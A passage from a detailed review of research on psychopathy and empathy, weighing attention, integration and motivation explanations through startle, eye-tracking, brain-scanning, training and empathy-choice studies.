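| Colour of the box | Letter | No deficit found |
| Case of the letter | Box | No overall deficit, but weaker in those with good working memory |
| Case of the letter | Letter | Weaker than in other prisoners |

The deficit therefore appeared only when the prisoner was already concentrating on the letter as the warning arrived. A man incapable of fear should have shown the deficit in all four conditions. Failing to find a deficit in the other conditions doesn't prove there was none, but the deficit changed with the task in two separate samples, which is good evidence that attention matters.

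In 2013, the group repeated the four conditions with 24 psychopathic inmates and 25 others in a mobile brain scanner, focusing on the amygdala, a region that helps detect threats. Again, the psychopathic men responded less than the others only when they were already concentrating on the letter. In that condition they also had more activity in parts of the left prefrontal cortex that support selective attention. The more active these parts were in a psychopathic man, the less his amygdala responded (correlations from −0.44 to −0.73). The other inmates showed no significant link.

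Newman's group took this to mean that intense concentration blocks the response to threat. The causation could also run the other way, because a man whose amygdala hardly reacts to the red box will find it easier to concentrate on the letter. In many of the conditions, even the non-psychopathic inmates' amygdalas did not respond significantly more to threat than to safety, so we can learn little from finding no difference between the groups. The researchers reply, correctly, that the pattern closely matched the startle results, but this means their conclusion depends mostly on the startle experiments.

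The scanner study also included only white men. The researchers said this was because laboratory findings in white offenders often do not generalise to African American offenders. This is a serious limitation for a theory about what psychopathy fundamentally is.

### Other people's fear

In all of these experiments, the danger was to the prisoner himself. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (2013) defines fear as "the state that accompanies the anticipation of an aversive outcome", a definition that does not involve empathy. A man who feels no fear of a shock while he is busy might also feel nothing for a crying stranger while he is busy, but the startle experiments did not test this.

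Experiments on how children recognise fear in faces come closer to answering this question. Mark Dadds and colleagues studied children with callous-unemotional traits, which include little guilt and little concern for others. Researchers treat these traits as the childhood counterpart of the emotional side of psychopathy. *Emotion Processing in Children with Conduct Problems and Callous-Unemotional Traits* summarises their first experiment, with boys from the general community. When the boys looked at faces freely, those with more callous traits were worse at recognising fear (a correlation of −0.36). The association disappeared when the researchers told the boys to look at the eyes (0.05) and returned when they told them to look at the mouth (−0.24).

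Wide eyes are the clearest sign of fear in a face, so this suggests that the callous boys had not been looking at the eyes. In *Reduced eye gaze explains "fear blindness" in childhood psychopathic traits* (2008), Dadds's team tested this by tracking the eye movements of 100 boys with an average age of 12. Those with high psychopathic traits paid less attention to the eyes. Within that group, the boys who more often looked at the eyes first were better at recognising fear (a correlation of 0.50).

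This is the clearest case of a simple instruction about attention removing a deficit that concerns other people. But the instruction restored recognition, which is part of cognitive empathy, so a boy who can now label a face as frightened might still not share the fear or care about it. Sebastian et al. (2013) pointed out that nobody knew whether the amygdala played any part in the improvement.

The improvement does not show that the boys' emotional responses are normal, either, because the same instruction works in someone with known damage to a region central to emotion. *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* (2015) describes a patient known as SM, whose amygdala does not function properly. She too failed to look at the eyes and had difficulty recognising fear, but her performance became normal when researchers told her to look at the eyes. Dadds's team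 linked attention to emotion, suggesting that a poorly functioning amygdala fails to direct the children's attention to the eyes.

*Do Children with High Callous-Unemotional Traits Have Attentional Deficits to Emotional Stimuli?* (2024) describes the eye-tracking evidence as inconclusive, since several teams found that callous children looked less at the eyes but others did not. A systematic review from the same year, *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits*, includes two studies that help show how much inattention to the eyes can explain. Sharp and others showed 417 children only the eye region of faces, so the children could not look at the mouth instead. As Dadds would expect, callous traits did not predict how well they recognised basic emotions such as fear, but the traits did predict worse recognition of more complex emotions. Stevens and others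 found that children with psychopathic traits were worse at recognising sadness in voices, a task that does not involve looking at eyes. That study had only nine children in each group, so it needs repeating.

White and colleagues (2012) tested the attention theory more directly in young people with callous traits. They showed them fearful faces with lines beside them and asked them to judge whether the lines were parallel. The callous group's amygdala responded less to the faces than the comparison group's when the judgement was easy, but not when it was difficult. White and colleagues saw this as evidence against an attention bottleneck, presumably because a harder task should make the bottleneck worse. Newman's group replied that a hard enough task leaves nobody with much attention to spare, so everyone ignores the faces and the groups look alike. Researchers have found this in healthy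 people, so the reply is reasonable. But a purely emotional deficit would also explain the weak response during the easy task, so the experiment does not favour the attention theory either.

### From attention to integration

The basic attention theory explains the instruction effect, because an instruction to empathise makes attending to other people's feelings the goal. Shane and Groat say in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* that their result is "generally consistent" with Newman's theory, although their experiment did not test it.

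The theory is less able to explain the weak responses that came before the instruction. In the Dutch experiment, the patients only had to watch the film of two hands, so it is not obvious what goal could have distracted them. In the 2011 startle experiment, psychopathic people responded normally unless another task had already captured their attention, so the Dutch patients should have responded normally to the film.

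Hamilton and colleagues propose that psychopathic people are slow to combine the parts of a complex scene, a theory they call impaired integration. To respond to someone's pain, an observer has to put together a movement, a facial expression, what caused the injury, and perhaps a memory of something similar. If doing so takes unusual effort, some parts will go unprocessed even when the person is looking straight at the scene. On this account, the patients in the scanner might have seen the hands clearly but not taken in what the contact meant.

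According to the theory, children who rarely combine information in this way also give the relevant brain networks less practice, so these networks develop fewer long-distance connections. Hamilton and colleagues think this affects the salience network, which picks out what is important, and the default mode network, which is active when people reflect on themselves or take someone else's perspective. They expect the network for deliberate, goal-directed thinking to develop normally because it matures earlier. To explain the Dutch result, they propose that this network can activate the weaker ones when the person makes an effort.

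In support, they describe a 2013 experiment by Baskin-Sommers and others, who measured startle while offenders looked at emotional pictures. As the researchers expected, psychopathic offenders responded weakly to new pictures but normally to familiar ones, which take less effort to process.

This result makes the repeated viewing in the Dutch study a bigger problem, though Hamilton and colleagues do not discuss this. If familiarity is enough to restore a normal response, the patients might have responded more normally the second time even without any instruction. Shane and Groat's study does not have this problem because an instruction came before every picture.

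More generally, the theory may have become hard to test. Hamilton and colleagues expect emotional deficits when emotional information is secondary to a goal, has several parts, or must be linked to memory. Almost every real encounter with a suffering person meets at least one of these conditions. Unless they can measure in advance how much integration a scene requires, they could explain any result after the fact. They acknowledge that the fundamental claims have yet to be substantiated and that there is little direct evidence about the networks.

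They also note that if psychopathic people's brains have different wiring, normal performance need not come from the normal process.

### Training attention

If poor attention to context causes weak responses, training people to attend to context should strengthen those responses. Baskin-Sommers and colleagues tested this in 2015 with male inmates who had high Factor 2 scores. They divided the inmates by Factor 1 score into a psychopathy group and an "externalizing" group, who were impulsive and antisocial but less cold. This defines psychopathy more loosely than the usual cut-off of 30.

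The researchers randomly assigned 124 men to one of two computer-based programmes, each lasting an hour a week for six weeks. One trained attention to context, for example by having the men notice when a task's rules had changed. The other trained self-control under emotional pressure, with exercises such as holding their breath or stopping a response when money was at stake. Each programme matched the supposed weakness of one group, so half of the men received training meant for the other group. This is a good design because it controls for the general effects of practice and of a weekly break in prison routine.

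To see whether any improvement carried over, the researchers gave the men five different tasks before and after the programme. Psychopathic men who had trained their attention had an average change score of 0.31, compared with −0.15 for those who had trained self-control. On the three tasks most relevant to psychopathy, including the startle task, the scores were 0.42 and −0.12. The externalizing men showed the opposite pattern across the five tasks, with scores of 0.19 after self-control training and −0.43 after attention training.

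The researchers standardised these scores, so zero appears to mean the average change in the whole sample rather than no change. The four averages for the five tasks nearly cancel out, as they should in that case. The scores show that psychopathic men gained more from attention training than from self-control training, but not how much anyone improved in absolute terms, or whether attention training harmed the externalizing men, as the researchers suspect. The final analysis also left out 21 of the 124 men, some because they had moved to another prison and others because their results were outliers. Removing people after random assignment can bias the comparison.

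None of the five tasks measured empathy, which is the bigger limitation. The researchers also didn't measure violence, drug use or reoffending, and they say the effects on behaviour outside the laboratory are unknown. They cite a 2012 study by Dadds and others, in which children with callous traits became more empathic after practice in perceiving and interpreting emotions. That is closer to the evidence needed to support the attention explanation, although such practice may teach children about emotions as well as direct their attention.

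The trial is evidence that psychopathic offenders can improve on these tasks and that the type of training matters, which fits the attention theory better than the idea of a fixed incapacity. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt about the original cause, because training could improve performance whatever caused the deficit.

### The size of the effect

In *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) combined results from 94 samples with 7,340 participants. The average correlation between psychopathy and problems with response modulation was 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. That is modest for a theory meant to identify the core of the condition. The effects varied a lot with the task, the measure of psychopathy and the participants' race, and there were signs that studies with negative results had gone unpublished.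 Smith and Lilienfeld concluded that the theory is unlikely to explain psychopathy as a whole, at least in its current form, though they thought the newer versions might be useful for treatment.

Newman's side replied that the meta-analysis supports one of their central claims, because the deficit appeared in emotionally neutral tasks as well as emotional ones. They also accused Smith and Lilienfeld of confusing the theory with the tasks used to test it, and of misunderstanding which results it predicts. This objection has some merit, because if the theory predicts deficits only under certain conditions, averaging across many tasks will make the effect look smaller. But defenders of a theory can also decide only after a task fails that it was never a proper test. The reply also doesn't remove the concern about missing studies, since publication bias can affect a well-chosen set of tasks too.

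Some other results are hard to fit with a general attention limit. Smith and Lilienfeld found response modulation problems in both dimensions of psychopathy. But in *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019), a meta-analysis of male offenders, weak bodily responses to threat were associated with Factor 1 and not with Factor 2, where the correlation was almost zero (−0.005). If the attention problem causes the weak responses, people with high Factor 2 scores should have them too. A defender of the attention account could answer that these people also tend to overreact emotionally, as Baskin-Sommers and colleagues argue, and that the two tendencies cancel out. That is possible, but the account then needs a second process to explain the results.

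*Differentiating Psychopathy from General Antisociality Using the P3* (2012) examines the P3, a brain response that occurs when something catches a person's attention. The response was smaller in offenders than in healthy people, whether or not the offenders were psychopathic. But the psychopathic group showed a similar difference to healthy people between their responses to unexpected events and to the targets they were looking for. People who fail to register anything outside their current task would be unlikely to show this pattern. *A reduction in the pupil's response to affective sounds in psychopathy* (2022) mentions an experiment that found no link between psychopathic traits and the pupil's response to unpleasant images, even when the focus of attention was changed. Low psychopathy scores could explain that result, since some effects may appear only at levels of psychopathy that are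 rare outside prisons.

### Does the emotional deficit come first?

James Blair, who traces psychopathy to a poorly functioning amygdala, explains the attention findings differently. In most people, the amygdala boosts the brain's response to a frightened face or a threatening signal, which draws their attention to it. If the boost is weak, a person keeps attending to whatever he is already doing, so he looks unusually focused. If he deliberately attends to the signal, he no longer needs the boost. This accounts for the startle results about as well as Newman's theory does.

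The best reply is that psychopathic people are also less distracted by conflicting information in neutral tasks, which a weak emotional boost cannot explain. They therefore probably have some difference in attention that does not come from emotion. That difference may not cause the emotional one, because a person could have both independently.

One way to decide is to test whether emotional signals attract psychopathic people's attention automatically. The results so far conflict. *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment* (Hoppenbrouwers, Munneke and colleagues, 2017) found that fearful faces did not speed up attention in people with elevated psychopathic traits, which fits Blair's account. But *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* (2024) compared reactions to fearful and neutral faces in 21 psychopathic and 43 other offenders and found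 no sign of a specific problem with fear. The data were about five times more likely if the groups did not differ in this respect than if they did, which is some evidence that there is no difference, not just a failure to find one.

Some evidence also shows people responding weakly to emotional material they have clearly taken in. *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* describes an experiment in which offenders learned that certain faces signalled something unpleasant. Those with extremely high PCL-R scores showed little or no bodily fear in response. Yet the participants with the weakest bodily responses rated the same faces more negatively, so they seem to have understood the signal without reacting to it. However, *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* (2016) reports normal bodily fear in one subgroup of psychopathic participants, and larger amygdala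 responses in the psychopathic participants overall than in the comparison group.

Burley, Gray and Snowden (2018), in *Emotional Modulation of the Pupil Response in Psychopathy*, studied 82 offenders with mental disorders. Those with high Factor 1 scores had weaker pupil responses to negative images and angry faces, but not to anything positive. A general limit on attention should weaken responses to positive images too.

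The attention and emotion accounts may overlap more than the debate suggests. Moul, Killcross and Dadds proposed in 2012 that one part of the amygdala normally triggers quick, involuntary shifts of attention to important things, and that this part is underactive in psychopathy. In their theory, the attention problem and the emotional problem have the same source.

### Why would it make people callous?

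A general attention limit should make people miss all sorts of things. It could explain why someone walks into a lamp post while texting or forgets their own appointment, but it is less clear why it would make them callous.

Hamilton and colleagues' answer is mainly developmental. A child who rarely takes in other people's distress has fewer chances to learn from it and gets less practice at seeing things from other people's point of view. They cite research in which children who took others' perspectives less were later less empathic and helpful. By adulthood, this early problem with taking in information has become a lasting lack of feeling for others. Upbringing and surroundings then influence what goals the person pursues, and some of these will be antisocial.

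The answer is plausible but looks incomplete when psychopathy is compared with other conditions. Hamilton and colleagues note that, in network theories, autism also involves fewer long-distance connections in the brain, yet it does not typically lead to conning people. They reply that the network for deliberate control works better in psychopathy, and that psychopathic people develop antisocial goals. But then the goals explain much of the callousness, and the attention problem explains only why nothing interferes with pursuing them.

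The attention theory also has trouble explaining lack of remorse. If a man hurt his neighbour because he was too focused on her money to notice her distress, he should be sorry once somebody points out what he did. Yet lack of remorse is one of the traits that raters score on the PCL-R, and they look for it in an interview about the person's life, which can include discussion of the harm he has done. Manipulation raises a similar problem. A con artist often needs to know whether his victim is frightened or lonely, so according to the attention theory he should notice these feelings. If he does, and exploits them, inattention cannot explain why they don't stop him.

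*Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (2025) links these traits to approaching frightening material and appraising it in ways that suggest enjoyment. This again concerns a person's own fear, but someone who enjoys being frightened has noticed the threat and evaluates it differently from most people. The same might be true of someone who sees another person's distress and carries on.

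Hamilton and colleagues' own theory allows for this. They suggest that psychopathic people need effort to process anything their current task does not require, and that they don't make that effort when it outweighs the benefit. After enough repetition, ignoring such things may become automatic. But how much benefit a man sees in taking in his neighbour's distress depends partly on how much he cares about her, which is a matter of motivation.

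## Do they choose not to empathise?

The motivation explanation starts from the observation that other people's distress is easier to ignore for someone who gains nothing by noticing it. Some versions of the theory involve nothing that most people would call a choice, although its supporters often use that word, which suggests a person who feels moved by someone else's suffering and decides to resist.

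### Empathy as a motivated response

Zaki, a psychologist at Stanford University, developed his theory in 2014 to resolve a conflict in research on empathy in general. In some studies, empathy looks automatic. Newborns cry when they hear other babies cry, and adults copy each other's facial expressions within a fraction of a second without meaning to. In others, empathy depends heavily on the circumstances. For example, people respond less to the pain of someone from a rival group. Zaki proposed that people have motives for and against engaging with other people's emotions, and that these motives can shape even the automatic part of the response.

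He lists three reasons to empathise. Sharing someone's happiness is pleasant, empathy helps people form relationships (affiliation), and it makes them look good to others and to themselves (desirability). He also lists three reasons to avoid it. Sharing someone's suffering is painful, feeling sorry for people can lead to giving up time or money, and sympathy for a rival makes it harder to compete.

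People can act on these motives by choosing which situations to enter. Zaki describes an experiment in which Pancer set up an unstaffed charity table in a busy university walkway and measured how far away people walked. They walked farther from the table when it displayed a picture of a suffering child than when it displayed one of a healthy-looking child. People can also pay more or less attention to what someone feels. Women often judge others' thoughts and feelings better than men do, but in an experiment by Klein and Hodges this advantage disappeared when the researchers paid participants for good performance. People can also reinterpret what they see, for example by deciding that a homeless man is exaggerating or has only himself to blame.

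Since attention is one of these tools, the motivation and attention explanations can describe the same event. If a man never looks at his neighbour's face while he talks her out of her savings, an observer can't tell whether he has no attention to spare or prefers not to see it.

The evidence for Zaki's theory is uneven. The theory combines six motives with three ways of acting on them, which gives 18 predictions. More than 30 studies support some of these, such as the prediction that people in competing groups reinterpret each other's suffering, but researchers have hardly tested others. Most of the evidence also comes from studies of other topics, which Zaki reinterpreted in terms of motives.

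### How a payoff can change the decision

Suppose a man sees a colleague crying at her desk. The table gives invented values to his reasons for and against empathising with her, first on an ordinary day and then on a day when he has just learned that she will decide whether he gets promoted.

| Reason | Ordinary day | She decides on his promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feelings | 0 | 0 |
| A better relationship with her | +2 | +6 |
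| Looking like a kind person | +1 | +1 |
| Sharing her distress | −2 | −2 |
| Time he may have to give up | −3 | −3 |
| Competition with her | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−2** | **+2** |

If he empathises only when the total is above zero, he walks past on the ordinary day and stops on the other. Only the value of the relationship differs between the two days. He can read her face and share her feelings equally well on both, so a researcher who saw him only on the ordinary day might wrongly conclude that he lacked the ability.

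Zaki proposes that drawbacks and benefits together produce a net signal for or against engaging. He doesn't claim that people add up numbers to get it, and he says they need not be aware of their goals or of how they pursue them.

An instruction to empathise could work in the same way, by making empathy more desirable. Most people who volunteer for an experiment want to do what the researcher asks, and a patient in forensic care may have extra reasons to seem cooperative. People with psychopathy are known for managing the impressions they make as well as for callousness, so a request might plausibly motivate them even when another person's pain did not.

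### Psychopathy as strategy

Groat and Shane, who ran the scanning study of people on probation and parole, apply this thinking to psychopathy as a whole in *A Motivational Framework for Psychopathy* (2020). They divide existing theories into those that attribute psychopathy to insensitivity to emotional or unpleasant information and those that attribute it to a failure to allocate mental resources well in complex situations. Both kinds treat psychopathy as a malfunction. Groat and Shane propose that it stems from "more strategic, motivated processes", and they try to redescribe its best-established features in those terms. They say they want a new theory partly because successful treatments based on the old ones have been slow to develop.

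A man who collects debts by threatening people does better if their fear doesn't affect him, because it would make his work unpleasant and might make him lenient. On a deficit theory, he drifted into this work because he doesn't respond to other people's fear. On a motivational theory, he may fail to respond because he is trying to collect the debts, and he might respond normally to his own daughter's fear.

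The idea goes back to work by Shane and the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who suggested that some people strategically minimise their negative feelings. In *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, Shane and Groat cite this work when they raise the possibility that psychopathic people are less motivated to respond emotionally.

*Self-deception and failure to modulate responses* (Peterson et al., 2003) illustrates how such a motive could resemble a problem with attention. Participants played a card game in which 19 of the last 20 cards lost. People who scored high on self-deception questionnaires were more likely to play to the end and lose all their money. The researchers concluded that self-deceivers ignore evidence that they are making a mistake. Newman had used a similar game to show that psychopathic offenders carry on when they should stop, which he attributed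 to poor response modulation. Self-deceivers are not psychopaths, so the later result doesn't refute Newman's explanation, but it does show that the behaviour has another possible explanation.

### Refusal, habit and indifference

People who say that psychopaths "choose" not to empathise may mean any of several things.

One way of not empathising is to refuse deliberately. For example, a con artist might notice that he is starting to feel sorry for his victim and make himself think about the money instead. He knows what he is doing and could do otherwise, at least in the everyday sense.

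Another is habit. Zaki describes an emergency doctor who has to suppress her reaction to the first terrible wound she sees but, by the thousandth, has no reaction to suppress. He cites research in which doctors' brain responses to pictures of needles piercing people were weaker than normal as early as 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which is probably too fast for a decision. A weak automatic response on a brain scan therefore does not rule out the motivation explanation, because the response may have weakened through repeated suppression. But it would be misleading to say that the experienced doctor chooses not to react each time. If a psychopathic adult acquired a similar habit as a child, perhaps in a violent home, he may never have made a choice he could be blamed for.

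The third is indifference, in which the person sees no reason to engage but isn't avoiding anything. PsyPost's *Study sheds new light on why it makes sense to psychopathic individuals* (2019) reports related research by Joseph Sakai and colleagues at the University of Colorado. They suggest that psychopathic people live in a world "relatively lacking in positive emotional responses", which makes them less likely to help others. Someone who gets no pleasure from helping others or seeing them cheer up lacks one of the usual reasons to get involved.

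Indifference and avoidance can lead to the same behaviour, but a change in circumstances affects them differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an avoidant man has reasons worth 6 for comforting a friend and 8 against: 5 because her grief upsets him and 3 because he is busy. An indifferent man has no reasons for comforting her and only 2 against, because he is slightly busy. Both stay away. If both get the afternoon off, the avoidant man's total rises from −2 to +1 and he goes to see her. The indifferent man's total rises only to 0, so he still has no reason to go.

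The two also differ in what they assume about emotion. Shane and Peterson's idea requires a working emotional response, because a person can only be avoiding the distress of empathy if empathy would distress him. Indifference doesn't require one, and could even result from an emotional deficit, since someone who feels little when he attends to other people has little reason to keep doing it. In that case the motivation explanation would be true, but the affective deficit would explain the lack of motivation.

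Different psychopathic traits may involve different mixtures of indifference and deficit. According to PsyPost's *Researchers map the specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities*, people who scored high on egocentricity reported less concern for others, but their ability to understand others and mirror their emotions was relatively intact, which looks like indifference. People who scored high on callousness had less concern and also much less affective empathy. That looks more like a deficit, although a long-standing habit of not engaging could produce the same scores.

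Zaki does not think motivation replaces ability as an explanation. He suggests that children with little motive to empathise may avoid emotional situations and pay less attention to other people, so they get less practice and become less able to empathise. If so, a person's problem with motivation at age 5 could become a problem with ability by 35.

### Measuring the choice directly

Researchers usually infer a lack of motivation from a weak response, but they can also let people choose whether to empathise and count how often they do. Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues developed the Empathy Selection Task to do this (*Empathy Is Hard Work*, 2019).

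The participant chooses between two decks of cards on a screen, usually 40 times. After each choice, a photograph of a person appears. In the first version, the photographs showed child refugees. If the participant picked the empathy deck, he had to try to feel what the child was feeling and write a sentence about the child's feelings. If he picked the other deck, he had to stay detached and write a sentence about the child's age and sex. Researchers count how often he picks the empathy deck. Nobody asks him to donate or help, so he has no need to avoid empathy to protect his time or money.

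Across 11 studies with 1,204 adults recruited online, participants picked the empathy deck only 35.5% of the time on average, and slightly less often as the task went on. The rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 27 percentage points.

Participants might have avoided the empathy deck only because describing feelings is harder than writing down someone's age. Cameron and colleagues therefore ran versions in which participants had to give three words about the person's emotion for both decks, but had to share the emotion only for the empathy deck. They still avoided the empathy deck. They did so for happy faces as well as sad or angry ones, so they were not just protecting themselves from distress. In another study, participants made hypothetical choices between $2 for empathising and a smaller sum for the other deck. On average they were indifferent when the smaller sum was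 $1.61, meaning they would give up 39 cents to avoid empathising once.

Participants also rated the empathy deck as more effortful and unpleasant, and felt less successful at it. The feeling of being bad at empathy was the strongest predictor of avoiding it. To test whether this feeling caused the avoidance, the researchers gave participants false feedback during practice. Those told they were good at empathising and mediocre at describing picked the empathy deck 48% of the time in one study and 51% in another. Those told the reverse picked it 22% and 33% of the time.

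This complicates the distinction between ability and propensity. Someone may avoid empathy because he is bad at it, or thinks he is, so rarely choosing to empathise in a test need not mean that he could do it well if he wanted to. If psychopathic people find empathy unusually hard, they should avoid it more often even if they care about other people as much as anyone does.

The results also provide a useful baseline. When ordinary people can avoid empathising with a stranger at no cost, they usually do. Avoiding empathy is therefore not distinctive of psychopathy, and the motivation explanation needs psychopathic people to avoid it more than others, or in situations where others would not. (Ordinary people don't always avoid it either. In one of Cameron and colleagues' supplementary studies, which used short written descriptions of events instead of bare photographs, participants preferred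 to empathise.)

To compare individuals, the task also has to give the same person roughly the same score each time. Researchers tested this by giving it twice, two weeks apart, to 47 people online and 42 students. The reliability was 0.67 online and 0.65 among the students, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same score. That is reasonable for a laboratory task, but lower than the 0.81 and 0.78 for the concern and perspective-taking scales of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker. If the true correlation between psychopathic traits and avoiding empathy were 0.30, and the psychopathy questionnaire had a reliability of 0.80, studies using this task would find a correlation of about 0.22 on average.

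The online participants picked the empathy deck 31% of the time and the students 42%, although the two groups had similar scores for concern and perspective-taking. The likely reason is that people who do online studies for money want to finish with as little effort as possible. A low score may therefore partly reflect a dislike of effort in general, which would matter in research on psychopathy because impulsive and irresponsible people may put less effort into any dull task. Researchers have since taken the task beyond healthy volunteers, for instance to patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*

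### When the other person matters more

If people with psychopathic traits lack the motive to empathise with strangers, they should respond better to people they have a reason to value. Zaki describes two studies that support this prediction. Arbuckle and Cunningham (2012) found that undergraduates with more psychopathic traits behaved less generously towards strangers, but not towards members of their own group. Gervais and colleagues (2013) had participants play a game in which they could cooperate with or exploit another player. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to exploit the other player, but only if that person was irritating or had little in common with them.

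These results are hard to explain with a fixed inability to care about anyone. However, both studies measured how people behaved, not what they felt. Members of one's own group are more likely to return a favour, and someone who expects this could be generous to them without feeling empathy.

Groat (2021), in *Influencing motivation to empathize in individuals with heightened psychopathic traits*, measured empathy more directly and got a different result. Participants did an empathic accuracy task, which tests how well they can judge what another person is feeling. Members of the public with more psychopathic traits were less accurate about those closest to them, although Groat had expected them to do better when the other person was closer. Generosity and accuracy may respond to different motives, but this result makes it harder to claim that psychopathic people empathise normally with anyone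 they value.

Some studies measure how much effort people will make for someone else's benefit. Participants typically decide whether to do something tiring for a reward that goes sometimes to them and sometimes to a stranger. A person who would squeeze a hand grip hard to earn £2 for himself, but would do it for a stranger only if the stranger got £4, discounts the stranger's reward more steeply. Most people do this to some extent. *Individual differences in empathy are associated with apathy-motivation* cites earlier research in which the gap between working for others and working for oneself was related to psychopathic traits in ordinary people. Measuring this gap helps account for general laziness, since a lazy person also avoids working for himself.

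But a person who works less hard for others may know how they feel, and even share the feeling, and still not want to make the effort. The result is more about willingness to help than willingness to empathise. Something similar seems to happen with fairness. In *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it*, Dolan (2025) reports that people with more psychopathic traits were less likely to punish unfair behaviour, especially when doing so would leave them worse off, and that self-interest explained this better than a failure to see the unfairness.

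### Ability without disposition

Petri Kajonius and Therese Björkman's study comes closest to the "can but don't" claim in its wording. Dolan (2019) reports in *Psychopathic individuals have the ability to empathize* that they tested 278 people from a human resources community in Sweden. They measured the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a manipulative and cynical approach to other people). Participants with more of these traits reported being less disposed to empathise, but the traits were unrelated to their ability to empathise.

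The conclusion depends on how the researchers measured ability. They used the part of the Multifaceted Empathy Test in which participants name the emotion in a photograph, which measures a form of cognitive empathy. The disposition statements covered different things, such as not feeling sorry for people who have problems. Participants with dark traits could recognise emotions but reported caring less about them, which fits the old picture of intact cognitive empathy and reduced concern. This doesn't show that they could share or care about people's feelings if they wanted to. To show that, the researchers would have needed to measure the ability and the disposition to do the same thing.

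Questionnaires about dark traits and about empathic disposition both ask about callousness. Someone who admits to it in one will probably admit to it in the other, which creates part of the link between the traits and low disposition. Participants with higher cognitive ability also did better on the photographs, so the test partly measures general intelligence. Kajonius warned that the results can't be generalised to people with a clinical diagnosis, who "may very well be lacking the ability" as well as the disposition.

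### Power and the free choice to empathise

The most direct test of choice comes from a 2024 preprint, *High Psychopathic Trait Individuals’ Decisions to Empathize are Influenced by Power Dynamics*. In the study, 158 psychology students at a Canadian university completed a questionnaire about psychopathic traits and an Empathic Choice Task. Each trial described a social situation and let students choose to empathise for the other person's benefit (which the researchers call virtuous empathy), empathise for their own benefit (non-virtuous empathy), or merely observe.

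The students chose to empathise in 74% of trials. As the researchers had predicted, those with more psychopathic traits chose it about as often as everyone else. The researchers suggest that people high in psychopathic traits may choose to empathise as often as others, whatever their ability. If they are right, the "don't" half of the pattern is wrong for this group, or at least does not come from a lower preference for empathy.

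Overall, students with more psychopathic traits did not empathise for selfish reasons more often, although the researchers had also predicted that they would. Higher scores on one subscale, which measures ruthless self-interest, were associated with more selfish empathy. Students with more psychopathic traits also reported more selfish motives on a separate questionnaire, and their answers differed more from their choices in the task. They may have tried to look good in the task, or their answers to one of the measures may have been inaccurate.

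A later, unplanned analysis produced the finding in the title. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to choose virtuous empathy when the other person in the scenario had power over them, and more likely to choose selfish empathy when they had the power. This makes sense if they adjust their empathy to what they can gain, being considerate to a boss and exploitative to a subordinate. The scenario in which the other person has power also resembles the situation of a prisoner or patient whom a researcher has asked to empathise.

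The power finding is the weakest of the results. The researchers looked for it after their main prediction had failed, the effects only approached statistical significance, and they acknowledge that the sample may have been too small. It is a good hypothesis for a new study, but it shouldn't yet count as much evidence for the motivation explanation.

The finding that students chose empathy equally often is stronger, because the researchers predicted it and the sample was reasonable for the purpose. If the observed correlation was zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.16, so a strong relationship is unlikely. The larger doubt is about what the task measures. Two of the three options were forms of empathy, so a student picking at random would choose empathy 67% of the time, not far below the observed 74%. The students also only had to say what they would do. In the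 Empathy Selection Task, participants have to carry out their choice, and they pick empathy about half as often. People with psychopathic traits could say they would empathise as often as anyone else, yet choose differently when empathy takes effort.

It is also odd that the researchers present their results as support for motivational theories, which began as an explanation of why psychopathic people empathise less. If psychopathic people want to empathise as often as everyone else, low motivation cannot explain their weak responses. To keep the theory, its supporters have to appeal to what psychopathic people want from empathy instead of how much they want to empathise. This may be correct, but it no longer explains why the patients in the Dutch scanner study responded weakly while they were just watching.

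### From students to offenders

The free-choice, group-identity and effort studies all recruited students or other members of the public, whose psychopathic traits were mostly mild. Their results would apply to offenders if psychopathy is a single dimension along which the same processes gradually become stronger, so that a student with a fairly high score is a milder version of a psychopathic prisoner. The results would not apply if some prisoners have an additional problem that is rare outside prison, such as an impaired response to other people's fear. The students might then be unwilling to empathise while the prisoners were unable to. Prisoners also face different incentives. A student who admits to being callous risks nothing, but a prisoner may worry that his answers will affect his release, and showing concern for others can make him look weak to other inmates.

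A review of research with offenders gives some support to the idea that they too can empathise. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* describes 66 studies, with 5,711 participants, that used the Psychopathy Checklist and a measure of empathy. Of the 1,672 results these studies reported, only 182 (10.9%) were statistically significant. The reviewers found little evidence that people who score as psychopathic on the checklist differ from others in their capacity for empathy.

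The reviewers used this crude method of counting results because the studies reported their findings too inconsistently for a proper meta-analysis. If there were no real differences, about 5% of the results should have been significant by chance, and twice as many were. But if there were substantial differences, high-powered studies should have found them more often than low-powered ones. Instead, 89.3% of the results from high-powered studies were null, compared with 81.5% from low-powered ones.

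The review therefore gives some reason to doubt that psychopathic offenders have a large, general empathy deficit. It does not particularly favour the motivation explanation, because a lack of motivation should also produce weak responses in ordinary tests. If offenders with high scores usually respond much like other offenders, all three explanations have less of a difference to explain.

### Can the motivation explanation fail?

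The motivational explanation fits every possible result if the only evidence of a person's motivation is the response it is supposed to explain. Researchers could then say that a psychopathic man was motivated if he responded normally to someone's pain and unmotivated if he responded weakly. They can easily do this by accident, because the theory allows for motives that are unconscious, that have become habits, or that reduced a person's ability to empathise years ago.

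In one of Groat's studies, students had to judge someone's emotions to detect lies, which was meant to make the emotional information useful. Groat expected this to help students with more psychopathic traits, but they became less accurate. In a further study, psychopathic traits again affected accuracy when the motivation was implicit, but not when the instructions explicitly told participants to increase their empathy. The result with explicit instructions agrees with the scanning studies, but the other results went against the predictions, as did the result about the people closest to the participants.

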